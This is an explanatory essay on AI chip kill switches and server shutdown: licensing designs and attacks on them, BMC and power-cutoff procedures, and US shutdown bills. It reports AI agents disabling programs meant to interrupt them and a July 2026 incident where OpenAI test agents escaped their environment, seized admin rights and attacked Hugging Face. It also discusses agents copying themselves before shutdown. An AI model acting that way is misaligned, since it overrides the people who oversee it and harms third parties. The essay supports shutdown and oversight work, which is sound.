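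NVIDIA replied the same evening that its chips have no backdoors and give nobody a way to access or control them remotely. On 5 August it published a longer denial in English and Chinese, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* attributes to the company's chief security officer, David Reber. NVIDIA claims there that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It spends most of the post arguing that such features would be a bad idea. The post contains no audit, source code or design document that an outsider could check, although, according to Notebookcheck, the Chinese newspaper *People's Daily* had asked for "convincing security proofs".

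The most detailed case against the chip came on 10 August from a state-linked social media account. Yuyuantiantan's *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025) describes three ways to build a remote shutdown:

- a circuit in the H20's power-management module that cuts the power, or makes the voltage unstable, after a set time or at a certain temperature
- startup firmware that checks the chip's location or authorisation, then blocks or slows the chip
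- instructions hidden in an update to CUDA

All three are technically plausible, but Yuyuantiantan doesn't claim that anyone found such a circuit or code in an H20. In its simplest example, chips sold to China shut down after 500 hours of use. A chip in constant use reaches 500 hours in three weeks, and NVIDIA had been selling H20s in China before the April ban, so customers would have noticed the shutdowns.

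Yuyuantiantan also cites a report from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, which found that NVIDIA and other companies already sell chips with many of the functions that government control would require. These chips do have functions that a licensing system would need, such as signature checks on firmware and protected memory. But ordinary protection against hackers needs the same functions, so their presence doesn't show that a chip checks for a licence.

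Soon after the summons, CPO Magazine reported that there was no public evidence for the accusation. Neither government appears to have published a technical finding about the H20 since then.

### Why documents can't settle the question

A server's BMC can limit a GPU's power or turn off the whole server from another building, so NVIDIA's statement that nobody can control its chips remotely is too broad if taken literally. But for an H20 server in China, the Chinese operator normally holds the BMC account. NVIDIA or a US agency would need the operator's password, a route into the management network, or a flaw in the BMC to use the same function. The manual proves that remote shutdown exists but doesn't show that anyone outside China can use it.

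A Chinese inspector worried about foreign sabotage might do better to check the BMC before the GPU. Intruders have already exploited BMC flaws, and a foreign intelligence service that found one could switch off servers even if NVIDIA's chips had no hidden functions.

Proving that a GPU has no hidden function is much harder, because NVIDIA's firmware is closed and a secret trigger wouldn't show up in ordinary tests. Even if NVIDIA gave the Chinese regulator the source code, inspectors would still need to check the circuits, which they can do only by taking chips apart.

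Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, recommends this kind of check for a different design: inspectors audit the final layout, then dismantle and photograph a sample of manufactured chips. If every H20 contained the same extra circuit, one chip would be enough to find it. If only one chip in 100 had it, inspectors would need to destroy about 300 to have a 95 percent chance of including one:

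1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent.

They would also need NVIDIA's own design for comparison. NVIDIA has an obvious commercial reason not to give its design to a government that supports its Chinese competitors, so a refusal would be weak evidence that the company was hiding something.

### A licence measured in clock cycles

*Offline licensing* is a design in which a chip stops working unless it holds a valid, unused licence signed by an outside authority. Two American research reports proposed it in January 2024, one by Aarne, Fist and Withers and the other by Kulp and colleagues. Later that year, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) described a minimal version that a chip maker could deliver as a firmware update. This version needs three hardware features. Signature checks and rollback protection prevent the owner from running firmware that has no licence check. Secure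 non-volatile memory stores a record of used licences that persists when the power is off and that the owner can't rewrite.

NVIDIA's public description of the H100 suggests it has all three. Petrie could not tell how much of the secure memory is still free.

A licence is a small file containing the chip's identity, the licence's own number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that keep a chip's circuits in step. The system works like this:

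1. The owner sends the chip's identity to the regulator, for instance through a website.
2. The regulator decides whether the owner may use the chip. If so, it signs a licence with its private key.
3. The owner loads the licence. The chip checks the signature with a public key in its firmware, and checks that the licence is for this chip and has a higher number than any it has used before.
4. The chip permanently records the number and adds the allowance to a meter.
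5. The meter counts down while the chip runs. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.

The regulator disables a chip by not issuing its next licence rather than by sending an "off" command, so the method also works on a chip that has no internet connection.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. On a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles per second, an assumed but realistic speed, it lasts

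10¹⁵ ÷ (1.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 667,000 seconds,

or about 7.7 days. At half that clock speed it would last twice as long, though the chip would do no more work in total. The unit measures running time rather than useful calculation. Petrie chose it because every chip can count cycles and because the aim is only to turn chips on or off.

If the owner switches the chip off after three days, the remaining 4.7 days are lost and the chip needs another licence when it restarts. Saving the unused time would require memory that the chip can update but the owner can't.

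The safest place to record used licences is in the chip's one-time fuses, but Petrie guesses that a chip may have tens or hundreds of unused ones. If each licence uses up one fuse, 100 fuses would support 7.7-day licences for only about two years. To cover five years, each licence would have to last at least 18 days, or six months if the chip had just 10 fuses. Restarts would use up the fuses faster. With longer licences, a chip can also keep running for months after the regulator decides to stop it.

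Petrie suggests that chips without enough secure memory could instead generate a random number at every start and wait for the regulator to sign it. The chip then needs no permanent record to prevent licence reuse, but the owner needs a reply from the regulator after each restart.

### Eight ways to defeat it

Petrie lists eight attacks on the firmware design and a possible response to each:

| Attack | Response | Remaining weakness |
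|---|---|---|
| Load altered or older firmware | Signature checks and rollback protection | If the maker signs a flawed version, owners can keep using it by refusing updates |
| Use a licence more than once | A permanent record of used licences | Secure memory may run out |
| Use one licence on many chips | A unique identity in each chip | The identity has to be very hard to change |
| Tamper with the meter | Compare several clocks and cancel the allowance if they disagree | Hard to prevent in general |
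| Run work in a way that avoids the licence check | Tie the check to operations the chip performs constantly | Depends on the chip's design |
| Disable the mechanism that stops the chip | Depends on how the maker builds it | There is no general defence |
| Steal the regulator's private key | Require several regulators to sign | A thief with enough keys can issue unlimited licences |
| Save up licences for later | Require signed proof that the chip has used its earlier licences | Adds another report that the chip must produce securely |

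A key stolen from the chip maker would be as useful to an attacker as one stolen from the regulator, because the attacker could use the chip maker's key to sign firmware that has no licence check.

Whether a licence check works also depends on which processor runs it. On an H100 in ordinary mode, an administrator may be able to turn off the GSP, which would also stop any licence check running on it. The FSP would keep running, but NVIDIA's public documents don't show whether it could count clock cycles while the GPU works.

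Petrie accepts that the firmware version is vulnerable to physical attacks, but argues that these attacks may need expensive equipment and be difficult to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

The main advantage of this approach is speed. Petrie estimates that a prototype would take three months, a sturdier version six, and deployment to chips already in use 12 months in the best case. However, only the chip maker can sign the firmware, and NVIDIA has since rejected the idea. Owners of existing chips would also have to install an update that limits their own equipment. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of future purchases or of the warranty. Those conditions might persuade a large cloud company, but not smugglers, who already buy without permission and can do without a warranty.

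### Thousands of locks on one chip

In the firmware design, an attacker who gets past a single check has the use of the entire chip. The *embedded off-switch* that Petrie proposed in 2025 replaces this check with thousands of small circuits called security blocks, spread across the chip. Each block controls something minor but essential, such as a piece of addition or a switch that sends data left or right, and works independently of the others:

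1. When the chip powers on, every block has an allowance of zero and keeps its part of the chip from working.
2. Each block generates a 128-bit random number.
3. The chip collects the numbers and the owner sends them to the authority.
4. The authority signs a separate licence for each number, and the owner loads the licences.
5. Each block checks its own licence with a public key built into its circuits, then raises its allowance.
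6. The allowance falls by one with each operation. At zero, the block stops its part of the chip again.

A chip with only some of its blocks unlocked would produce wrong results or none, so an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them.

The blocks would take up little space. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100.

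The design resists physical attack much better than firmware licensing does. Disrupting even one check with a laser or a voltage change is unreliable, and the attacker would have to succeed at thousands of separate places. Editing the circuits directly would be just as much work, and the features on modern AI chips are too fine for the most common editing tools. The blocks store no private key that an attacker could extract, and they need no permanent record of used licences because each licence works with only one random number. Petrie's goal is to stop a secret project with a budget of $1 billion from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. A government that takes part in designing or manufacturing the chips would be harder to stop.

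These conclusions come from analysing a design, and nobody has yet tested them by attacking a manufactured chip. Thousands of copies also offer no protection against a mistake they all share, because if one block wrongly accepted a particular faulty licence, every block of that type would accept it too. Petrie therefore suggests putting several types of block on the same chip, with different signature methods and some with no cryptography. A block without cryptography would compare bits of a long stored secret. Petrie estimates that it could withstand about a year of guessing even after five years of use had revealed half the secret.

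### The 10 kilobytes that leave the chip

To get its licences, each chip must send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers. Each block produces 128 bits (16 bytes), so a chip with 1,000 blocks would send 16 kilobytes and one with 10,000 would send 160 kilobytes. The 10-kilobyte figure therefore fits a chip with somewhat fewer than 1,000 blocks.

For an operator who has disconnected a data centre from the internet, any regular outgoing message is a risk. Suppose 10,000 chips each send 10 kilobytes twice a day, and someone has altered them all to send stolen data in place of the usual random numbers. They would send 200 megabytes a day, so copying a 1-terabyte model would take almost 14 years. But a password or encryption key would fit in one message from one chip. The operator would struggle to notice, because well-encrypted data looks like random numbers.

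Inspecting the chips' design and manufacture would reduce this risk. The operator could also limit the size and frequency of the messages, but couldn't remove them without losing the licences.

### Six to eight years

Petrie's 2025 paper gives no date for embedded off-switches, saying only that hardware takes years to design and that replacing what is already in use takes longer. The 2024 paper estimates that it would take two to four years to get secure hardware licensing into new chips. Ansari allows another four years for such chips to come into wide use, which makes six to eight years from the decision to build the blocks. That period hasn't begun, since no chip maker has announced that it will build them.

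### Whether a switch helps hackers

NVIDIA compares building a shutdown switch into a chip to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It calls such switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and single points of failure. Its GPUs are in CT scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars, so a stolen shutdown command could do serious harm.

Its historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while keeping a way to decrypt them. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government abandoned the project within three years. Yuyuantiantan uses the same example to argue the opposite about NVIDIA, claiming that after the failure, American officials learned to install backdoors quietly.

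NVIDIA's objection is convincing against a remote "off" command, because anyone who stole the means to send it could disable many machines at once, and the owners might have no way to refuse. Offline licensing has no such command. A thief with the authority's key could issue licences to smugglers, which would ruin the export control, but could not use the key to shut down a hospital's scanner.

An attacker who wanted to shut down other people's chips would have to stop their licence renewals, for example by deleting the authority's keys or disrupting its service. If owners renew 7.7-day licences on different days, only about 13 percent of chips stop on each day of an outage. This gives the authority some time to recover, and longer licences give it more.

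Splitting control of the keys makes them harder to steal, though it can also make refusal easier. Suppose five organisations each hold a key and the chip accepts a licence with any three signatures. A thief needs three keys, and so does someone who wants to stop all licences by destroying keys. In general, if *k* of *n* holders have to sign, a thief needs *k* keys, while *n* − *k* + 1 refusals or lost keys are enough to stop everyone:

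| Signatures required | Keys a thief needs | Refusals or lost keys that stop every chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 of 7 | 5 | 3 |

Requiring unanimity gives the best protection against theft but the worst against sabotage. Backup copies protect against lost keys, but they give a thief more places to find one.

It is also difficult to recover from the theft of a key. In the firmware design, the chip maker could release an update with a new public key, but an owner who benefits from the stolen key wouldn't install the update. The embedded design has its public keys in the circuits, where nobody can change them. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that a theft affects only some of them.

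### When an honest owner loses a licence

Distributed blocks make the chip harder to unlock illegally, but they add parts that can fail for a legitimate user. Suppose each of 10,000 blocks has a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly refusing a licence, and one refusal is enough to spoil the chip's work. The chance that a chip fails is then

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 percent.

In a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, that would be about 100 chips. Petrie replies that chip makers already use testing and spare circuits to cope with faults in other small components, and could do the same here. The spare circuits would need careful design, because an attacker could use any path around a faulty block.

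A more important difference between the two designs is how they recover from power cuts. An owner can keep spare firmware licences on a disk and load one as soon as the power returns. This isn't possible with embedded off-switches, because each block loses its allowance and generates a new random number. After a blackout, none of the data centre's chips would work until the owner had exchanged numbers with the authority, even if the owner had always obeyed the rules. Petrie suggests using satellite links or carrying the numbers on a storage device if the blackout also cuts the internet connection.

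This would cause an expensive delay for a company training a language model, but a hospital might have to cancel scans. The authority could give hospitals longer licences, but those wouldn't help after a power cut, which always resets the allowance to zero. A safer rule would leave the blocks out of chips for medical equipment and require them only in the large accelerators used to train AI models.

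Offline licensing addresses much of NVIDIA's concern about hackers, but it requires a licensing service that is never down for long. The licensing authority, more than the chip, would be the "single point of failure".

### What foreign buyers would accept

NVIDIA's other concern is trust. The H20 dispute suggests how a foreign government might react to a real switch, since China acted on suspicion alone. By 12 August 2025, Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government or national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). 德正 (2025) reported for Deutsche Welle that the H20 then brought in 80 percent of NVIDIA's revenue in China.

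Chinese officials might have discouraged H20 purchases even without the fear of backdoors. Yuyuantiantan also criticised the chip as slow and inefficient, and quoted a security expert who wanted China to replace foreign hardware. But a licence that a US agency could withdraw would have given officials a much better argument against buying than any they had in 2025.

China has acted against an American chip maker on security grounds before. In 2023, the memory company Micron failed a Chinese cybersecurity review. According to Geopolitechs, operators of critical infrastructure had to stop using its products, and other Chinese companies became wary of Micron.

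Petrie argues that licensing could increase sales, because a government might allow exports to customers it would otherwise exclude. This argument is most persuasive for buyers who could not otherwise get NVIDIA chips. Buyers in allied countries can already get them without a licence check, so licensing would only make these buyers more dependent on the US government. Some might choose a slower chip from another country instead.

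Sharing the signing keys among several countries could reassure foreign buyers who fear being cut off. If licences needed signatures from any three of five governments, no single government could cut off a buyer. But the US would then need other governments' help to cut off a smuggler. A government therefore can't give foreign buyers this assurance and also keep the power to disable chips on its own to enforce its export controls.

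NVIDIA's objection that users wouldn't know about a switch or consent to it is weaker for offline licensing, because every buyer would know about the requirement, much as they know about an export rule. Buyers would still have no control over it after paying for the chip.

### Foster's licensing bill

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, told Reuters in spring 2025 that he was planning a bill on exported chips. Regulators would write rules for tracking the chips and for preventing them from starting without a proper export licence. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* described preventing startup as much harder technically than tracking. Foster said he would discuss the details with chip makers.

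Foster and seven other lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the bill called for location verification, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Three months later, Yuyuantiantan nevertheless presented both tracking and remote shutdown as Foster's aims when it argued against the H20.

Foster returned to the licence check in a November 2026 interview with *MIT Technology Review*. He plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences for operating advanced processors. Infobae reports that each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting, while ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?* says the chip would need a valid licence to run at all. If the check happens only when the chip goes online, a smuggler could avoid it by keeping the chip offline.

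Foster has not published a text, so it's unclear who would issue the licences, how long they would last and whether the rule would cover chips already sold. He also hasn't said publicly whether a chip would need an internet connection to verify its licence. If it did, a network failure could stop honest users from using their chips, and attackers could target the online service, so NVIDIA's objection would be stronger than it is against Petrie's offline designs.

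The bill's prospects have improved since 2025. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November 2026. The scandal over NVIDIA's links to a suspected smuggling company has also increased support for stricter controls in both parties. However, the Democratic majorities fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. NVIDIA would have a financial reason to oppose the bill if it expected to lose foreign customers. It earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips sold to the China region in the three months to October 2026, according to Eastland, although it has told investors not to count on any revenue from China.

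Even with a law in 2027, the first licensed chips would appear only when the technology was ready. Petrie estimates that a firmware version could be ready in 2028 if NVIDIA cooperated, and that new chips with secure hardware would arrive between 2029 and 2031.

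## Shutting down a server or cluster without its host software

An operator can stop an AI server by ending the job, turning off the machine or cutting the electricity. None of these requires a licensing law or a new kind of chip. The table lists six ways to stop a server, starting with the one that relies most on the host software.

| Method | What must still work | What the operator loses | What can restart by itself |
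|---|---|---|---|
| End the job | The program that schedules jobs, and the host's operating system | Unsaved work in that job | The job |
| Shut down the operating system | The operating system, even if the request comes through the BMC | Unsaved work in every job on the server | The server, if management software turns it back on |
| Force power off through the BMC | The BMC, its network and a valid account | Everything in the server's memory | The server, after a power cut |
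| Cut and restore all power, including auxiliary power | The BMC, its network and a valid account | The same, plus contact with the BMC while it restarts | The BMC, and perhaps the host |
| Switch off the rack's power unit | The unit's own controller, or a person at the rack | Everything running in the rack | Any server set to start when power returns |
| Open the circuit breaker | A person who can reach it, or the building's control system | Everything running on that circuit | Any server set to start when power returns |

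### Stopping the work through the host

Large clusters use a scheduler, such as Slurm or Kubernetes, to decide which servers run which job. Cancelling a job in the scheduler causes the least disruption because other jobs continue and a training run loses only the work since its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. But if 1,000 eight-GPU servers save a checkpoint every hour, cancelling just before the next one still wastes almost 8,000 GPU-hours.

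This method is also the easiest to defeat, because an intruder who controls the operating system can keep a program running after the scheduler has cancelled it. Világgazdaság's *Piros gombot akarnak az AI-hoz, Amerikában már törvénybe is foglalnák* (2026) describes experiments in which some AI agents altered or disabled the program meant to interrupt them, which let them finish their tasks.

Ordinary maintenance software can undo a cancellation too. NVIDIA (2025) describes an "autonomous job recovery" service in the manual for its Mission Control cluster software. The service looks for failing jobs and tries to restart them. It can restart a server, and Slurm can then put the interrupted job back in the queue if the user chose that option. An operator who wants a job to stay stopped has to make sure the service doesn't treat the stop as a fault.

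An administrator can also ask the operating system to shut down by sending the BMC a command, which NVIDIA calls a "graceful shutdown" on the GB200. The request arrives out-of-band, but the operating system still has to close its programs and finish the shutdown. A compromised operating system could ignore the request, so the administrator should set a time limit and force the power off if the server is still running when the limit expires.

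### Forcing the power off

The GB200's "force power off" command cuts the host's power immediately, even if the operating system has frozen or an intruder controls it. The sudden stop can damage files that a program is writing. It also erases anything in memory that might help investigators work out what the server was doing.

The same guide lists a "power cycle", which turns the host off and then on again. That is useful for repairing a frozen server but doesn't keep it off.

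A "virtual A/C cycle" simulates unplugging the server and plugging it back in. It also interrupts auxiliary power, so the BMC should restart along with the host. This may clear a temporary fault in the BMC, but it doesn't remove malicious firmware from the BMC's flash chip. The command goes through the BMC, so it won't work if the BMC isn't responding.

Network cards can make it harder to confirm that everything is off. According to NVIDIA, the Arm processors on a BlueField card have no fully-off state. After an administrator shuts down the card's operating system, the processors stay in low-power standby, and one of the standard status commands still reports that the power is on. An operator relying on that command alone might think the shutdown had failed.

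### Cutting power at the rack

In a GB200 rack, several power shelves supply the compute trays. Each shelf has its own network address and management controller, so it may still accept commands when a tray's BMC doesn't.

The operator has to turn off every power shelf. NVIDIA's reference design has six, each rated at up to 33 kilowatts. One rack in NVIDIA's examples uses 28.5 kilowatts with its GPUs idle, which is within the rating of a single shelf. In another rack, two of the eight shelves supply no power, but all 18 compute trays are up. The manual's sample settings list a shelf's power control as "none", so an operator should check in advance whether it can turn the shelves off remotely.

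The same goes for the DGX B200's power cords: the BMC stays on until all six are off.

Opening a circuit breaker is the most independent method, because someone can do it by hand without a computer. They have to know which breaker supplies the rack and whether the rack has a second supply. Mission Control has fields for recording where each circuit is, but an administrator has to fill them in.

The breaker also has to be between the rack and any backup power, because disconnecting a building from the grid may only start its generators. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a study of US shutdown powers, mentions two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power.

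Mission Control can already cut power automatically when coolant leaks. By default, if one or two devices in a rack leak, it turns off only those devices. If three leak, it turns off the whole rack and isolates it from electricity and coolant. To do this, it exchanges messages with the building's management software.

An operator could use the same connections for an emergency shutdown. However, Mission Control depends on host software because it runs on head nodes, which are ordinary servers that manage the others. An intruder who controlled a head node could block the shutdown and might be able to cause one by faking a leak.

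### Servers that start when the power returns

A GB200 server may start by itself when its electricity returns, depending on a setting that administrators change through the BMC. NVIDIA documents three options, which have different effects depending on how the operator stopped the server:

| Setting | Operator turns the host off through the BMC, and the electricity later fails and returns | Operator opens the breaker while the host is running, then closes it |
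|---|---|---|
| Always off | Stays off | Stays off |
| Last state | Stays off | Starts |
| Always on | Starts | Starts |

The "last state" setting is the easiest to misjudge because it keeps a server off only if the server was already off when it lost power. If an operator opens the breaker on a running server in an emergency, the server starts again when an electrician closes the breaker.

Once the server starts, the rest can follow without anyone's help. The operating system loads, the server rejoins the cluster and the scheduler may give it the interrupted job. A shutdown that is meant to last therefore needs several steps:

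1. Cancel the job and pause any automatic recovery.
2. Set the server to "always off".
3. Force the host off through the BMC.
4. Confirm the result with a power reading that doesn't come from the BMC.
5. If the server is still drawing power, cut its supply at the rack or the breaker.

In an emergency, the operator could force the power off and change the setting afterwards, as long as the electricity doesn't fail in between. The setting doesn't stop anyone with a suitable BMC account from turning the server back on.

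If a BMC isn't responding, the operator can't check or change its setting. It's safest to assume the server will start when power returns, so someone should disconnect it before closing the breaker.

### A cluster of 1,000 servers

Suppose an operator sends the power-off command to 1,000 eight-GPU servers, and 2 percent of the BMCs don't respond. The 2 percent is an assumption for this example, not a measured failure rate. The number of servers that keep running is

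1,000 × 0.02 = 20.

If the whole cluster was training one model, the job would almost certainly stop, because it would have lost 980 of its servers. But each of the 20 remaining servers could hold a complete copy of a finished 1-terabyte model and keep running it, because a DGX B200 has 8 × 180 = 1,440 gigabytes of GPU memory.

A second method of cutting the power reduces the number of servers left running. If it also failed 5 percent of the time, independently of the BMCs, an average of one of the 20 servers would stay on. But the failures may not be independent. If the operator controls both the BMCs and the rack power units over the same management network, one broken switch could cut off access to both, and all 20 servers would keep running. The second method should therefore include a person who can reach the breakers. If the 20 servers were in 20 different racks and each took five minutes,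 one technician would need 100 minutes.

The operator also has to find the servers that are still on. At 1,000 watts per GPU, the GPUs in 20 servers draw 160 kilowatts, compared with 8,000 kilowatts for the full cluster. A building meter might not show that load clearly while the cooling is still running, but a meter on each rack's circuit would.

The 2 percent of BMCs that fail to respond may not be random, because an intruder could change the passwords on the servers they wanted to keep. Operators can find ordinary faults beforehand by regularly checking that every BMC accepts a login and by testing the full shutdown on a few servers at a time.

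### Keeping management accounts away from the workload

Anyone with administrator accounts on all the BMCs can shut down the cluster with one command per server. They can also block a shutdown by changing the passwords, or undo it by turning the servers back on. A company that worries about an AI system resisting shutdown should worry as much about one turning off a hospital's servers.

A job running on an accelerator doesn't need a BMC account. The GB200's BMC has three types of account (Administrator, Operator and ReadOnly). A program that only collects readings can use a ReadOnly account, but software that turns servers on and off needs more rights. The machine running that software therefore needs as much protection as the BMCs, and shouldn't also run AI agents.

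The passwords should be stored where the workload can't read them. Otherwise, a separate management network may not help much, because the workload could use the passwords through any machine connected to both networks. The operator also has to close the channels from the host to the BMC.

The emergency team still needs the BMC passwords, and if the only copy is on the cluster, an intruder who controls the cluster could withhold it. A sealed copy kept elsewhere avoids this if someone updates it whenever the passwords change.

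Requiring two people to approve a shutdown would make it harder for one person to abuse an account. It would also slow the response to an emergency. An operator could require two approvals to shut down the whole cluster but let one person on duty turn off a single rack, where a mistake would do much less harm.

### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to an investigation by the research institute METR cited in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

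The agents also gained administrator rights inside OpenAI's research systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, they took full control of the operating system on a worker server, then of a Kubernetes cluster. They also obtained access tokens for the service that held OpenAI's secrets. Responders later removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created.

OpenAI's account of the incident and its response doesn't mention management controllers (BMCs), firmware or cutting power to servers. The controllers may still have played a part, but the account provides no evidence that they did. OpenAI was using a managed cloud service for the cluster, where the cloud company normally controls the BMCs, so OpenAI may not have had accounts on them.

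The incident is still relevant to BMC security because agents with the rights that OpenAI describes could normally read BMC passwords on a cluster that keeps them in the Kubernetes secrets store. The agents might then be able to turn servers off or lock the operator out of the BMCs.

OpenAI's response took place in stages:

- **27 June:** A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that they didn't need to stop the run.
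- **5 July:** OpenAI took a compromised software-package server offline. It rebuilt the server and resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.
- **8 July:** Agents reached the public internet through the rebuilt server.
- **20 July:** After new alerts the day before, OpenAI stopped the evaluations and found evidence linking its agents to the Hugging Face attack.
- **23 July:** By this date, staff had reported that all workloads using the main model's family were shut down.
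- **25 July:** OpenAI stopped all training and inference related to the main model, including models derived from it.
- **29 July:** OpenAI found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic.

A power switch would not have removed the main delays. On 27 June, staff knew which evaluation was responsible but didn't think it was dangerous enough to stop. The last checkpoint kept running because nobody had identified it. Cutting power to the servers would have been most useful once OpenAI knew which ones the agents controlled, because their operating systems were no longer trustworthy.

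OpenAI now plans a tool that can find and halt evaluations across the company by type of workload, agent or task. Its monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, on-call teams must pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. OpenAI is also working on a system to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

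These plans address the slow decisions of June and July. They describe stopping workloads but don't mention cutting power if that fails. If an agent gained control of the system that carries out the stop command, OpenAI or its cloud provider would still need a way to shut down the servers through the BMC or the electricity supply.

### Copies at other sites

OpenAI could search its own systems for the last checkpoint. A developer can't do this on servers that belong to someone else.

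Colgan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented case. A medium-sized firm licenses an AI model, adapts it for cyber operations and runs it on rented servers in another company's data centre. The agent breaks into several hundred organisations, creates unlisted login details and sends the firm false logs. The model's original developer has no control over the servers. The data centre's operator could turn them off, but any copy of the agent on other servers would keep running.

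Running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so copies can run in smaller and less visible places than the data centre that trained the model. Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that can't quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. They accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an agent that can move faster than people can find it.

The operator can reduce this risk by disconnecting the site from outside networks before turning off its servers. A server's 400-gigabit network card could in theory send a 1-terabyte model in 20 seconds:

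8,000 gigabits ÷ 400 gigabits per second = 20 seconds.

A real transfer would also need an open route and an equally fast receiver. But turning off 1,000 servers rack by rack could easily take longer than the transfer, which might give an agent on the last rack time to send a copy. The management network should stay connected internally, since the operator needs it to reach the BMCs.

### Proposed shutdown laws

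Two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to halt them. Világgazdaság reports that the response could begin with slowing a system down or restricting its access, and that the secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown in a catastrophe.

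Republican senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require a shutdown mechanism but leave control mainly with developers. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track an AI Emergency Button Act on 16 September. Republican congressman Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill with the same name eight days later. A third proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have NIST, the US standards institute, write guidelines for controlling AI agents. As of early October, none of these bills had become law.

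California has considered similar powers. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to study how to persuade or require developers to build emergency shutdown mechanisms. A state report in November proposed letting the state order a shutdown if there is an imminent risk of catastrophe and the developer can't or won't act, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* (2026). The shutdown order would stay in force during any court appeal.

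Under the California proposal, developers would prepare shutdown procedures with their cloud providers, and independent experts would regularly test them. The tests would check whether a model could resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. The report says that models already running on independent outside servers would be hard to disable.

### What an order would need to specify

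Colgan and colleagues criticise current US proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglecting how to stop it. They describe six increasingly drastic responses. Shutdown by the data centre's operator is the fourth, after monitoring, cutting network access and having the developer stop the model. The last is cutting off the electricity grid.

A data centre's operator may be unreachable, unwilling to act or compromised. A court could order it to act, but this would take time. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully cut an AI system's electricity quickly. Even if they could, backup power might keep the servers running. An order to the electricity company alone would therefore be weaker than one that also required the operator to turn off its servers and open the breakers behind its generators.

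*AI Kill Switches* (Ji, Feldgoise and colleagues, 2026) notes that a shutdown can affect anything from one chip to a whole data centre. Officials would need to know where the incident was coming from, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, who controlled that intervention and how to verify the result. Blocking an account might be enough to stop a person misusing a commercial model, but stopping an escaped agent might require several companies to act together.

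Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, also objects that lawmakers haven't settled who would order a shutdown, what it would turn off or when it would be justified. If a shutdown order covers one model but the operator has to cut a rack's power to stop it, other customers' work in that rack stops too.

Ansari rates restrictions by cloud companies as ready to use, and off-switches built into chips and other forms of remote disabling by an outside authority as still needing research and development. Forced power-off through a BMC is available now, but it depends on the operator's cooperation. On 28 September, NVIDIA launched Sentry, which IT Brew describes as hardware-level protection that monitors AI agents and quarantines those that exceed their limits. Quarantining an agent could be less disruptive than turning off its server, but it wouldn't replace a way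 to cut the power.

Lawmakers could make any of these proposals more practical by requiring operators to test a full shutdown on a sample of servers. The test should include unresponsive BMCs, loss of the management network and the return of power afterwards. Testing only with working BMCs would miss the failures that matter most in an emergency.
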